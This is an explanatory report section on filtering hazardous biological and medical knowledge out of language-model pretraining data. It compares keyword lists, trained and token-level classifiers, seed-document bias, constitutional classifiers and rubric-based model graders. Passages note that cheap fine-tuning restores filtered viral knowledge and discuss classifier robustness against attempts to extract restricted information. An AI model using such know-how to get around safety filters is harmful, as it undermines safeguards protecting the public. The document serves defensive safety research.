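In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data so that their openly released model would not spread the ability to design viruses dangerous to people. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. The model was poor at predicting the excluded genomes. Its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well the proteins worked in experiments, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. The team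 warns that further training on a specific task might get around the exclusion.

The protein model ESM3-open's developers filtered with both labels and keywords. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, they removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also used potentially harmful keywords to filter the part of the model that describes what proteins do.

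Neither project shows how broad an exclusion should be. The October 2026 study *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested this by training models with the same design on differently filtered data. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and the full corpus held about 49.5 million protein sequences. The researchers compared four filters, each of which removed everything that the narrower ones did:

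| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of corpus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

To build the widest filter, the researchers had to search by sequence as well as by label. They looked for proteins in the corpus that were at least 30% identical in sequence to a viral protein, which made the filter more than five times as large.

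The researchers also used official control lists to mark a group of especially worrying pathogens. Nine entries on those lists had no automatic match in the species database, and three viruses that cause human disease had no human host on record, so the team added all twelve by hand. The filters are broader than their names suggest. If one virus in a family infects humans, the narrowest filter removes the whole family, including viruses that infect only animals.

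On average, the filters worked as intended. In models with 650 million weights, the narrowest filter reduced the probability the model gave to the correct building block of a viral protein by about 10%. The widest reduced it by about 15%, although it removed 42 times as many sequences. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. When the researchers removed only some families of viruses, predictions got worse mostly for those families.

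However, the effect of filtering varied a lot between virus families. The researchers also had the models predict how mutations affect proteins, and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, removing all viruses lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124. Most of that drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018, even though the filter had removed every sequence labelled as viral. This may be partly because filtering can only take away what a model would otherwise have learned. In a separate test of how well the models predicted protein sequences, the losses tended to be larger for families that the unfiltered model predicted well.

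Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored overall performance on viral proteins to the level of the unfiltered model, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, and the labels used to remove them also make them easy to find.

A species label is only a substitute for a hazard definition. Removing viral sequences takes away data that vaccine researchers need, and the rule used for Evo 2 keeps sequences from all bacteria, including those that cause disease. The nearest equivalent for ordinary text is a list of virus names, which is much weaker because a name in an article shows only that the author mentioned the virus, while a sequence's label records where the sequence came from.

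### The case for lists

Despite these faults, keyword lists take very little compute to run. Searching for a string needs no specialised chips, and the work is easy to split among many ordinary processors. The list used by O'Brien and colleagues cleared more than 91% of the corpus, which left far fewer documents for any slower tool a developer might run next. When a list is used as a first pass like this, low precision matters less, as long as recall is high.

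People can also read a list. An expert who spent five seconds on each of the 6,178 terms would finish in under nine hours, and could remove unsuitable ones such as "bioinformatics". No one can check the millions of weights in a classifier this way. A full list might itself point people towards hazardous subjects, which limits what can be published. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the risk categories they used to select terms, so outsiders can see that a term in the sample is on the list but not which category put it there.

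Finally, a list gives the same result every time, and a developer can trace each removal to the terms that caused it. If a term removes mostly harmless text, the developer can delete it and count the restored documents before training begins. Dodge and colleagues could measure the side effects of the C4 list because its rule was public and they could run the same pipeline with and without it.

Removing too much text may also do less damage than the precision figures suggest. A model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on text filtered by the blocklist alone averaged 55.5% on four general tests, compared with 56.1% for the model trained on unfiltered text. But three of those tests cover everyday reasoning and language, so a loss of medical or biological knowledge would hardly change their scores. On the fourth, a broad exam that includes those subjects, the filtered model scored 43.2%, compared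 with 44.9% for the unfiltered one.

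## Trained classifiers: how they read and score text

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each piece of evidence in a text, unlike a keyword list, which gives every listed term the same weight and ignores the words around it. The classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the text resembles the hazardous examples.

Most classifiers first turn the text into a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, and then combine them:

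z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until hazardous examples score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. The main types of classifier differ in how they produce the numbers.

A score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of texts with that score are hazardous, even though it looks like a probability. The score depends partly on the mix of training examples. About a third of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier were labeled hazardous, and the share in their test set was similar. They removed text that scored above 0.0105, while Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939. We can't tell from these thresholds which filter was stricter.

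### From word pairs to language models

FastText takes the least compute to run of the trained classifiers, orders of magnitude less than even a small language model. It learns a short list of numbers for each word or pair of neighbouring words, averages the lists over the document and scores the average. In Chen and colleagues' version, built from word pairs, "viral vector" can raise the score while "vector space" lowers it. But the model ignores the order of the pairs, so a set of instructions and a warning against following them may get similar scores.

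An encoder is a language model that reads a whole passage at once, so the numbers it computes for each word can reflect the words before and after it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned all 395 million weights of the encoder ModernBERT-large on 198,184 labelled documents. The model can read 8,192 tokens at a time, almost seven times the length of an average document in their corpus. In early trials it did better than two older encoders, BERT and SciBERT, probably because it can read more text at once.

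Chen and colleagues instead fine-tuned a small language model. They say only that it is much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. Language models that generate text normally read from left to right, so a classifier built on one can base its score on the numbers the model computes at the last token, which can reflect everything before it.

Training a linear probe leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the weights in the formula above. The probe uses the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Rathi and Radford preferred probes to fine-tuning because they wanted a classifier less likely to pick up accidental differences between the two groups of examples.

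A classifier's size matters because it may have to read the entire corpus. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads. At that rate, ModernBERT-large would need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations to read the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to train each model, or 1.4% of the computation used for that training. A model with 70 billion weights would need more than twice as much computation as the training. Chen and colleagues faced the same problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best on their test documents but cost too much to run on the whole corpus.

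O'Brien and colleagues saved computation by running ModernBERT only on documents that their keyword list had flagged. Their most computationally intensive filter added 0.83% to the computation used for training. More than half of this went to having a language model rewrite papers as extra examples, and less than a third to running the classifier. A full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that model documentation often omits how much data the developer filtered and how much computation this took.

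### Comparing the predictions of two models

The holdout-loss method uses the fact that a language model predicts text better if it has trained on similar text. The developer takes a general model and makes a second version that specialises in hazardous material, then has both predict the same document:

score = average over tokens of [log P(token, specialised model) − log P(token, general model)]

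If the specialised model typically gives each token twice the probability that the general model does, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If both predict the document equally well, the score is 0. The general model is needed because some text, such as a standard copyright notice, is easy for any model to predict.

Chen and colleagues made one version of the specialised model by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents, and another by putting harmful documents in the prompt of a model that had not learned to refuse requests. Both versions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method is one of the most compute-intensive because it needs predictions from two models for every document.

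Developers also use this type of comparison to find data to keep. In *CoLoR-Filter*, Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues choose pretraining text by how much better a model predicts it after training on examples of the desired kind. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) applies the comparison to single tokens in fine-tuning data, using one reference model made less safe and another made more useful.

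A drawback of using this method for hazardous knowledge is that the developer must build and guard a model that is unusually good at predicting dangerous text. The specialised model will also learn the style of its training examples. If they are all journal articles, it may get better at predicting harmless journal articles too, and the filter would then remove some of them.

### How chunks change the boundary

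A document longer than the classifier can read has to be split into chunks, and the developer needs a rule for combining their scores. O'Brien and colleagues flagged a document if any of its chunks scored above the threshold. Like flagging a document for a single passage, this rule puts long documents at a disadvantage. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless document of 20 chunks is

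1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To bring this back down to 1%, the developer would have to cut the error rate per chunk to about 0.05%. That means raising the threshold, which would let through more hazardous documents that are only one chunk long.

Chunks from one document usually share a subject, so a classifier that misclassifies one is more likely to misclassify the others. The true figure would therefore be between 1% and 18%. Filling 20 of ModernBERT's chunks also takes about 164,000 tokens, the length of a substantial book. With 500-token chunks, a research paper of 10,000 tokens would be enough.

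Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier, which looks for medical text, combines chunks differently. It averages the numbers for all the chunks and scores the average. For a linear classifier, this is the same as averaging the chunks' values of z. If a document has 19 harmless chunks, each with z = −4, and one hazardous chunk with z = 4, the hazardous chunk scores 0.98, so the any-chunk rule would flag the document at almost any threshold. The average z is −3.6, which gives a score of only 0.03. Averaging has the same weakness as a keyword density score. Which method is better depends on how much hazardous content the decision rules require.

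Changing the scoring method can have a large effect even when the detector stays the same. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tested detectors for patterns of reasoning in text, switching to the highest score among chunks of 128 tokens and resetting the cut-offs to allow at most 5% false alarms. One detector's recall fell by 31 percentage points, although it got better at rejecting texts with only superficial cues, while other detectors hardly changed.

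### Labelling single tokens

Rathi and Radford avoided combining chunks by classifying every token. They needed millions of labelled tokens for training, far more than people could label by hand, so they took the labels from inside a language model.

A language model represents each token it reads as a list of thousands of activations, which are hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Many features are active mainly on text about one recognisable subject. Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.

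They had one language model describe each feature and a second one decide whether the description was medical. After they dropped features whose descriptions fitted poorly, 600 medical features remained. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features had activations on it four or more standard deviations above their average. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This step lets the labels cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", where only one word is distinctively medical.

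The written definition of medicine therefore affected the labels mainly when a language model read short descriptions of features. The definition excludes epidemiology and healthcare policy, for example, but the labels can reflect that only if the autoencoder has separate features for those subjects. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the labels are noisy, and they chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results.

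Running Gemma and the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team used them to label a sample and trained linear probes on smaller models to reproduce the labels. The words that show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program may come before or after it, so the team trained two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, and gave the probes the activations of both.

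| Model that supplies the activations | F1 on test set |
|---|---:|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million weights | 0.812 |
| Encoder trained on educational web pages, 65 million | 0.834 |
| Two one-directional models, 61 million each | 0.880 |
| The same, with half of their training text from PubMed | 0.877 |
| Larger pair, 113 million each | 0.885 |
| Largest pair, 224 million each | 0.894 |

Most of the improvement came before the team made the models larger. The first pair has less than a third as many weights as ModernBERT-large, but it was trained on the same kind of text that it would later classify. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, while Rathi and Radford only fitted a probe to it, so the comparison doesn't show that O'Brien and colleagues chose the wrong model.

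Rathi and Radford also trained a document classifier on the largest pair, and its F1 was 0.941. That score measures agreement with a language model's verdicts on whole documents, while the token classifier's 0.894 measures agreement with the autoencoder's labels for single tokens, so the higher score doesn't mean that the document classifier is more accurate. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but by the autoencoder's labels only half the tokens in those documents were medical. A filter can therefore have a high document-level F1 and still remove as much non-medical text as medical text.

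Even two document-level scores can be hard to compare. Glarou and Jaggi used almost the same definition of medicine, but their document classifier had an F1 of 0.78. They used a different labeling model and a different encoder, and tested the classifier on randomly chosen web pages.

### Removing tokens or whole documents

Rathi and Radford's token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents, but only 37% of documents were more than a tenth medical. About 40% of documents therefore contained some medical text but no more than a tenth, and a document filter would tend to leave that text in.

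A token filter can use either loss masking or removal. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the text as context but leaves them out of the training loss, so the model is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the original. This is more thorough but leaves gaps in the surrounding text.

To compare filters fairly, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights and varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of tokens. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered ones were better at predicting biology papers.

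They also estimated how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with token removal took about 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on medical text. For document filtering, the figure was about 30 times. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text, so computing grew with the square of model size. On medical text, the token-filtered model was therefore about as good as an unfiltered one with roughly 20 million weights, and the document-filtered model about as good as one with 330 million. These figures come from a single threshold for each filter, so they don't show how the filters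 would compare if both reduced biology performance equally.

Glarou and Jaggi built both kinds of filter again. They removed documents containing 20% of the corpus's tokens, or 15% of tokens individually (20% for the largest model). They then measured how much worse the models became at predicting the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model:

| Model size (weights) | Documents: medicine | Documents: biology | Tokens: medicine | Tokens: biology |
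|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | +1.27 | +0.44 | +3.04 | +1.01 |

Token filtering did about twice as much damage as document filtering to both medicine and biology. With both filters, the loss in biology was between a quarter and a third of the loss in medicine, so at these settings token filtering was stronger but no more selective. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared filters at equal medical loss. The document filter could not have been made much stronger, since in tests it already removed 99% of the documents labelled medical. The models probably learned much of their remaining medicine from passages in documents about other subjects.

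The kind of filter also affected later safety training, in which Rathi and Radford taught their largest models to refuse medical questions while answering other requests. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

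All these results concern medicine, which has a distinctive vocabulary. The description of a dangerous procedure may consist largely of ordinary laboratory words that are hazardous only in combination. Nobody has shown that token labels can mark such a description without also marking routine laboratory work.

### Learning from weak labels

An autoencoder may have too few features matching a hazardous subject to provide labels for it, so Rathi and Radford tested whether token classifiers could learn from cruder labels. They had a language model label whole sentences or documents as medical or not, then gave every token the label of its sentence or document. Many of these labels were bound to be wrong, since medical articles contain plenty of ordinary words, but the resulting classifiers were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than those trained on autoencoder labels. Models trained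 on text filtered this way also came close to those trained on text filtered with the finer labels, although the gap widened as the models grew.

A second experiment tested whether a classifier can do better than the one that supplies its labels. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier based on a pair of models with 13 million weights and used it to label new examples. They then trained a stronger classifier, based on the largest pair, on those labels alone. The stronger classifier beat the weak one on tokens but was consistently worse on documents.

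One possible reason is that the team's sample had 128,000 documents but 8.2 million training tokens, and random mistakes in the labels are more likely to cancel out when there are more examples. Mistakes that follow a pattern, such as marking all of virology as hazardous, would not cancel out.

A developer could therefore have experts judge whole documents and still train a token classifier, which would save a great deal of labelling. But the language models that supplied labels in these experiments were far more capable than the models trained on the filtered text. Rathi and Radford expect such comparatively strong labellers to be harder to find for larger models, and a company training the most capable model yet would have no stronger model to label its data.

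## How seed documents decide what a classifier learns

A classifier learns only from the seed documents and their labels, so the written hazard definition has no direct effect on its training. If most of the hazardous seeds are journal articles and most of the harmless ones are recipes and news stories, a classifier can do well by recognising journal articles.

### What the score estimates

Let π be the share of seeds that carry the hazardous label. Let p₊(x) be the probability of drawing a text like x from the hazardous seeds, and p₋(x) the probability of drawing it from the harmless ones. If f(x) is the classifier's score for x, training usually imposes a penalty of −log f(x) when the label is hazardous and −log(1 − f(x)) when it is harmless. Texts like x therefore add this much to the average penalty:

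−πp₊(x) log f(x) − (1 − π)p₋(x) log(1 − f(x))

Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives the score with the lowest penalty:

f(x) = πp₊(x) / (πp₊(x) + (1 − π)p₋(x))

The same result is easier to read as odds:

f(x) / (1 − f(x)) = [π / (1 − π)] × [p₊(x) / p₋(x)]

The last fraction is the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the text is under the hazardous seeds than under the harmless ones. It reflects every difference between the two sets, including format, register and topic, even when the difference is unrelated to danger. Real classifiers only approximate the formula, because they have to generalise from a limited number of seeds. The seeds barely constrain the score when neither set contains anything like x.

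The score also depends on the mix of seeds. O'Brien and colleagues used seeds with π = 34%, so an ideal classifier trained on them would give a score of 0.5 to a text with a density ratio of about 1.9. In a corpus where one document in 1,000 is hazardous but which otherwise resembles the seeds, that text would have only about a 0.2% chance of being hazardous. Their threshold of 0.0105 corresponds to a density ratio of about 1/49, so an ideal classifier would flag any text unless it was at least 49 times more likely under the harmless seeds than under the hazardous ones.

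An invented example shows how much depends on the harmless seeds. Suppose 80% of the hazardous seeds read like virology abstracts, and 60% give a usable laboratory procedure. Only the procedure matters to the hazard definition. Of the harmless seeds, 20% give a procedure. If the developer takes them from ordinary web pages, 2% read like virology abstracts, but if it takes many of them from harmless virology papers, 60% do. With equal numbers of hazardous and harmless seeds, and style and procedure independent within each set, the ideal scores are:

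| Text | Harmless seeds from the web | Harmless seeds rich in virology |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstract style, procedure | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Abstract style, no procedure | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Plain style, procedure | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Plain style, no procedure | 0.09 | 0.20 |

For an abstract without a procedure, for example, the density ratio in the first column is (0.80 / 0.02) × (0.40 / 0.80) = 20, which gives a score of 20/21. That is far above the score for plain-language instructions, so any threshold low enough to flag the instructions would also flag the abstract. In the second column the instructions score higher than the abstract, even though the definition and the hazardous seeds are the same.

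### Quality filters and whose writing they prefer

Developers had already met this problem with quality filters, which try to keep well-written web pages and discard the rest. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Each text was labelled by its source, not by a person judging its quality. The positive examples came from Wikipedia, e-books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the negative examples were a random sample of the web. On new text from the same sources, the rebuilt classifier had an F1 of 0.90.

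Researchers scored articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers to find out what the classifier had learned. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9. Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, also tended to score higher. The scores did not correspond to ratings of how factual news outlets are, or to literary prizes.

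These preferences fit the seeds. The most common sites among the Reddit links are British and American news outlets, which publish a lot about politics and sport in an impersonal style. The newspapers did not come from a random sample of schools, and the measured features explained only about a third of the variation in scores. Still, the study shows that a classifier can separate its seeds very well without measuring the quality its builders had in mind. A hazard filter whose hazardous seeds are research papers could learn similar preferences and remove text partly for being long, formal and impersonal.

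### The O'Brien seeds, source by source

O'Brien and colleagues were aware of this risk. They began with the WMDP biology papers, which experts had already sorted into two collections, but worried that a classifier trained almost entirely on scientific papers would struggle with the variety of a web corpus. They therefore added two more kinds of seed, which gave them this training set:

| Source | Hazardous label | Harmless label | Share hazardous |
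|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Papers sorted by experts | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewritten papers | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages labelled by a language model | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

The same knowledge can appear in a lecture, an exam or a news article. To keep the classifier from relying on format, the team used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to rewrite each hazardous paper and a sample of the harmless biology papers in all three formats. The team put all versions of a paper in the same set, either training or test, so that the classifier couldn't score well by recognising papers it had already trained on.

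The web pages were meant to make the seeds more like the text the classifier would score, which in the finished filter is only pages flagged by the keyword list. The team refined a prompt for the larger Llama 3.3 70B until its labels matched the existing ones well, then used it to label flagged pages. However, these labels depend on how Llama 3.3 interprets the prompt, and the classifier will learn any consistent mistakes in them.

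The team also added WMDP's collections on other subjects, including offensive hacking, chemistry and law, to the harmless side. The hacking texts would be labeled hazardous in a cybersecurity filter, but here they train the classifier to treat text about attacks or damage as harmless unless it concerns the biology topics. A developer that wanted to remove hazardous knowledge of both biology and hacking could not reuse this classifier without changing the labels.

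The last column of the table suggests a possible side effect. Because the team rewrote every hazardous paper but only some of the harmless ones, 71% of the rewritten texts carry the hazardous label. A classifier that could recognise only the source of a text would do best to score rewritten papers at 0.71, expert-sorted papers at 0.21 and web pages at 0.11. Features typical of the rewrites, such as numbered exam questions or the stock phrases of a small language model, may therefore raise the score of harmless text. The harmless web pages reduce this effect to the extent that they include real lectures and exams. Also rewriting every harmless paper three times would have removed the imbalance. By a rough estimate, it would have raised the filter's computation from 0.83% to about 1.6% of the computation used for training. Giving each harmless rewrite almost ten times as much weight when training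 the classifier would have had a similar effect with almost no extra computation, but the harmless rewrites would have been less varied.

### When harmless text near the boundary is missing

Li and colleagues used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of their biosecurity questions from the harmless biology set. This makes sense when the definition is based on topics, because a random sample of biology papers would include some on the target topics, and those would be wrongly labelled harmless.

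The exclusion does more damage when the definition is about danger. Suppose a virological term appears in 30% of the hazardous papers and 3% of the harmless ones, a density ratio of 10. If the developer drops every harmless paper that contains the term, p₋ falls to zero and the ratio becomes infinite. An ideal classifier would then give a score of 1 to every paper with the term. So a classifier can learn part of a keyword list from the seeds alone. O'Brien and colleagues had no access to Li and colleagues' list, but their classifier may have picked up some of its effects.

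Suppose experts could rate papers from 0 to 10 by how close they come to weapons-relevant work. If the hazardous seeds lie between 8 and 10, and exclusion leaves harmless seeds only between 0 and 4, any boundary from 4 to 8 separates the seeds perfectly. Research on vaccines or on tracking outbreaks might fall in the gap. Training doesn't penalise errors on these papers, so the classifier's scores for them depend on how it happens to generalise. Test papers from the same two collections won't reveal the problem, because they have the same gap.

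The 53,051 harmless web pages partly fill this gap. Each contains at least two terms from O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, so the classifier has many examples of virological vocabulary in harmless text. But these pages may not teach it to recognize harmless research papers, because it can learn to treat the same term differently in the two formats. This matters because a collection of academic papers supplied 23% of the tokens in the models' final training stage.

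Hazardous seeds can have gaps too. If a dangerous text is unlike any hazardous seed, p₊ is small and the text will probably pass the filter. *SHRED* (2026) found that for 7% of WMDP's biology questions and 54% of its cybersecurity questions, none of the longer words in the correct answer appear in the corresponding hazardous collection. For the other questions, many of the matches were coincidental.

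Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medicine and keep biology, so they chose seeds that included a good deal of text near that boundary. About three-quarters of their 128,000 documents came from seven collections, including PubMed, preprints in medicine and biology, and an encyclopedia of philosophy. The rest were educational web pages. They also labelled individual tokens, so a single biology paper could supply both medical and non-medical examples in the same format and register, which a classifier can't separate by recognising the kind of document they came from.

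### Seeds written from rules

A developer may have no labelled text for some of the hazards in its definition. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to have a language model write the seed documents. The paper's classifiers check conversations with a chatbot, but Chen and colleagues used the same approach to train the classifier in their data filter.

The process starts from a constitution, a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and naming common medications, and the restricted list includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

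A language model that has not learned to refuse requests then writes questions across all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. A second model removes any refusals, because a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. The team next has models paraphrase and translate the examples to add variety, adds ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors, and fine-tunes a language model on the result.

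This method links the labels to the written definition more directly than borrowing someone else's collection of papers, because each example comes from a category that people can read and dispute. If the definition changes, the developer can edit the list of categories and generate new seeds. The developer can also generate as much near-boundary text as it needs, which is hard to find in quantity on the web. However, it has to generate and protect a large set of hazardous text. A category such as "purifying restricted chemicals" also doesn't specify how much detail makes a document hazardous, so that threshold depends on what the model generating the examples writes.

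Synthetic text also differs in style from real text. If a model writes the harmful examples, its style becomes evidence of harm unless the same model also writes the harmless ones, in which case the style appears in both p₊ and p₋ and largely cancels out. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on a classifier for chatbot prompts, describes generated prompts as too grammatical and explicit compared with real ones. The company therefore based each generated prompt, harmful or harmless, on the length, tone and vocabulary of a real one.

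The mismatch could be greater for a data filter, because a model's answer to a question has a clear subject and is usually tidy, while a web page may combine an article with menus, advertisements and reader comments. Still, Chen and colleagues' best filter relied on a classifier trained this way, so seeds of this kind can work on a real corpus. Their synthetic test documents were less reliable, since the tool that did best on them made the filter worse. One reason may be that a classifier could tell the harmful and harmless test documents apart by subject alone.

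### Experiments that change the seeds

To test how much their harmless seeds mattered, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with ordinary conversations as the only harmless examples. Adding the synthetic harmless examples improved robustness, their measure of how well the classifiers block attempts to obtain restricted information, by more than 40%. The researchers think these examples help the classifier learn where harmless requests end, which allows a better threshold. The density ratio suggests another reason, which is that without synthetic text on the harmless side, the classifiers would have treated signs that a model wrote the text as evidence of harm.

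They then removed one group of harmless examples at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful text unrelated to chemistry, which the constitution for chemical weapons permits. Performance fell in every case, especially for the classifier that checks the chatbot's answers, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. A classifier therefore needs examples of ordinary text and of harmful text outside its definition, in addition to text near the boundary.

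Harmless seeds can also be too close to the boundary. In preliminary experiments, some automatically generated "benign" examples were so similar to the restricted categories that they made the training data noisier, so Sharma and colleagues left them out. Near-boundary seeds help only if they are labelled correctly, and labellers find text near the boundary the hardest to label.

The finished classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from the classifiers' limited ability to understand technical text, which better seeds alone might not fix.

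With the same seeds, Sharma and colleagues built the best classifiers when they started from a model that had only been pretrained. Safety training made the results worse, probably because it had taught the model a different idea of harm. For example, the model might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covered only explosives connected with chemical weapons.

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives the clearest example of a classifier learning an accidental difference. An early version had translations of the harmful prompts but not of the harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The company fixed this by translating the harmless prompts too.

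These experiments all concern classifiers that check conversations, and the evidence for data filters is less direct. Rathi and Radford took the labels their best token classifier had given to the corpus, flipped some at random, and trained models on the filtered text. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. But random flips don't show the effect of the systematic errors that biased seeds would cause. Glarou and Jaggi did not systematically vary the quality of their classifier, and they warn that missed subfields of medicine remain an open problem. They also used the classifier to sort some of their evaluation text, so the evaluation may have the same blind spots.

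### Choosing better seeds

The most direct remedy for missing near-boundary text is to add hard negatives, harmless examples chosen because a classifier is likely to get them wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* takes this furthest. Its rules divide harmful requests into thousands of narrow subcategories, each with a harmless counterpart that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary. For instance, a request for help with arson has a counterpart about investigating fires. Near-boundary prompts make up 48% of the training data, harmful ones 35% and general harmless ones 17%. The smaller of the paper's two classifiers had a better average F1 on seven tests than open classifiers up to 30 times its size, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the paired examples alone.

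Pairs can introduce accidental differences of their own. The instructions for each harmless counterpart name four to six real laws, court cases, agencies or similar references. If these appear mainly in the harmless counterparts, a classifier may learn that citing a law makes a text safe. The members of each pair also differ in the user's intent, which is the right contrast for a chatbot but not for a data filter that judges content. A pair for a data filter might be two versions of a methods section, one with the detail that the decision rules prohibit and one without it.

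In active learning, the developer chooses new seeds from the documents the classifier is least certain about. The developer trains a first version, has people label documents that score close to the threshold, adds them to the seeds and trains again. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they added harmless categories that an earlier classifier had flagged too often, which reduced false alarms in preliminary tests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* proposes creating targeted examples to teach classifiers exactly where the boundary lies.

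The first version can start from easy examples. *SeRe* (2026), a project that collected code-review comments about security, gave a comment a provisional label only if several small language models all agreed on it. This produces clear training data quickly but tends to leave out difficult cases, so a hazard filter would need later rounds to add them. Active learning can also miss cases, because it selects documents near the classifier's threshold for labeling. If the classifier confidently gives a low score to dangerous instructions written in plain language, nobody will label them.

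Labelling a random sample of the real corpus avoids that bias but is inefficient when hazardous text is rare. If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 10. Reading the documents that a filter flags would turn up far more, but only ones the filter can already detect. If the filter misses a tenth of the hazardous documents, labellers would have to read about 10,000 unflagged documents to find each missed one. A practical compromise is to use random samples mainly for harmless seeds and to look for missed hazards by other means, such as a search tool that works differently from the classifier or examples written by experts.

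How a developer finds seed documents also limits where it can use the classifier. The web pages that O'Brien and colleagues chose suit a classifier that runs only after their keyword list. Anyone who applied the classifier to a whole corpus would be relying on its scores for kinds of web page missing from its seeds.

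## Language models as graders: rubrics and their reliability

A model grader is a language model prompted to judge a text against a rubric. It doesn't need seed documents, because the developer can put the hazard definition, or decision rules based on it, directly in the prompt. This makes it the scoring tool closest to the written definition. But its verdicts still depend on how it interprets the words, and they can change with prompt details unrelated to the definition.

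### From a prompt to a label

A grading prompt usually states the task, lists the criteria, describes a scale and specifies the form of the answer. It may also include a few texts with their correct grades. A program inserts each document into the prompt, reads the score from the model's answer and compares it with a cut-off. Here is a harmless example, for a developer who wants a model that can't bake bread:

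> Judge how much this text teaches about making bread. Count something as an instruction only if a home cook could follow it. Ignore the author's purpose. Give the highest score that applies.
>
> 0: nothing about making bread
> 1: general facts about how people make bread
> 2: instructions for at least one step
> 3: a complete recipe
>
> Write one sentence of reasoning, then the score.

The filter removes any text that scores 2 or more. Suppose a newspaper profile of a baker mentions that she keeps her dough wet, folds it until it feels strong and chills it overnight. A home cook wouldn't know how wet to make the dough or what strong dough feels like, so the profile scores 1 and stays in the corpus. If the developer changes "a home cook" to "a trained baker" in the rubric, the same sentence counts as an instruction and the filter removes the profile. Hazard definitions involve the same choice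 of reader, since some concern help for novices and others concern help for experts.

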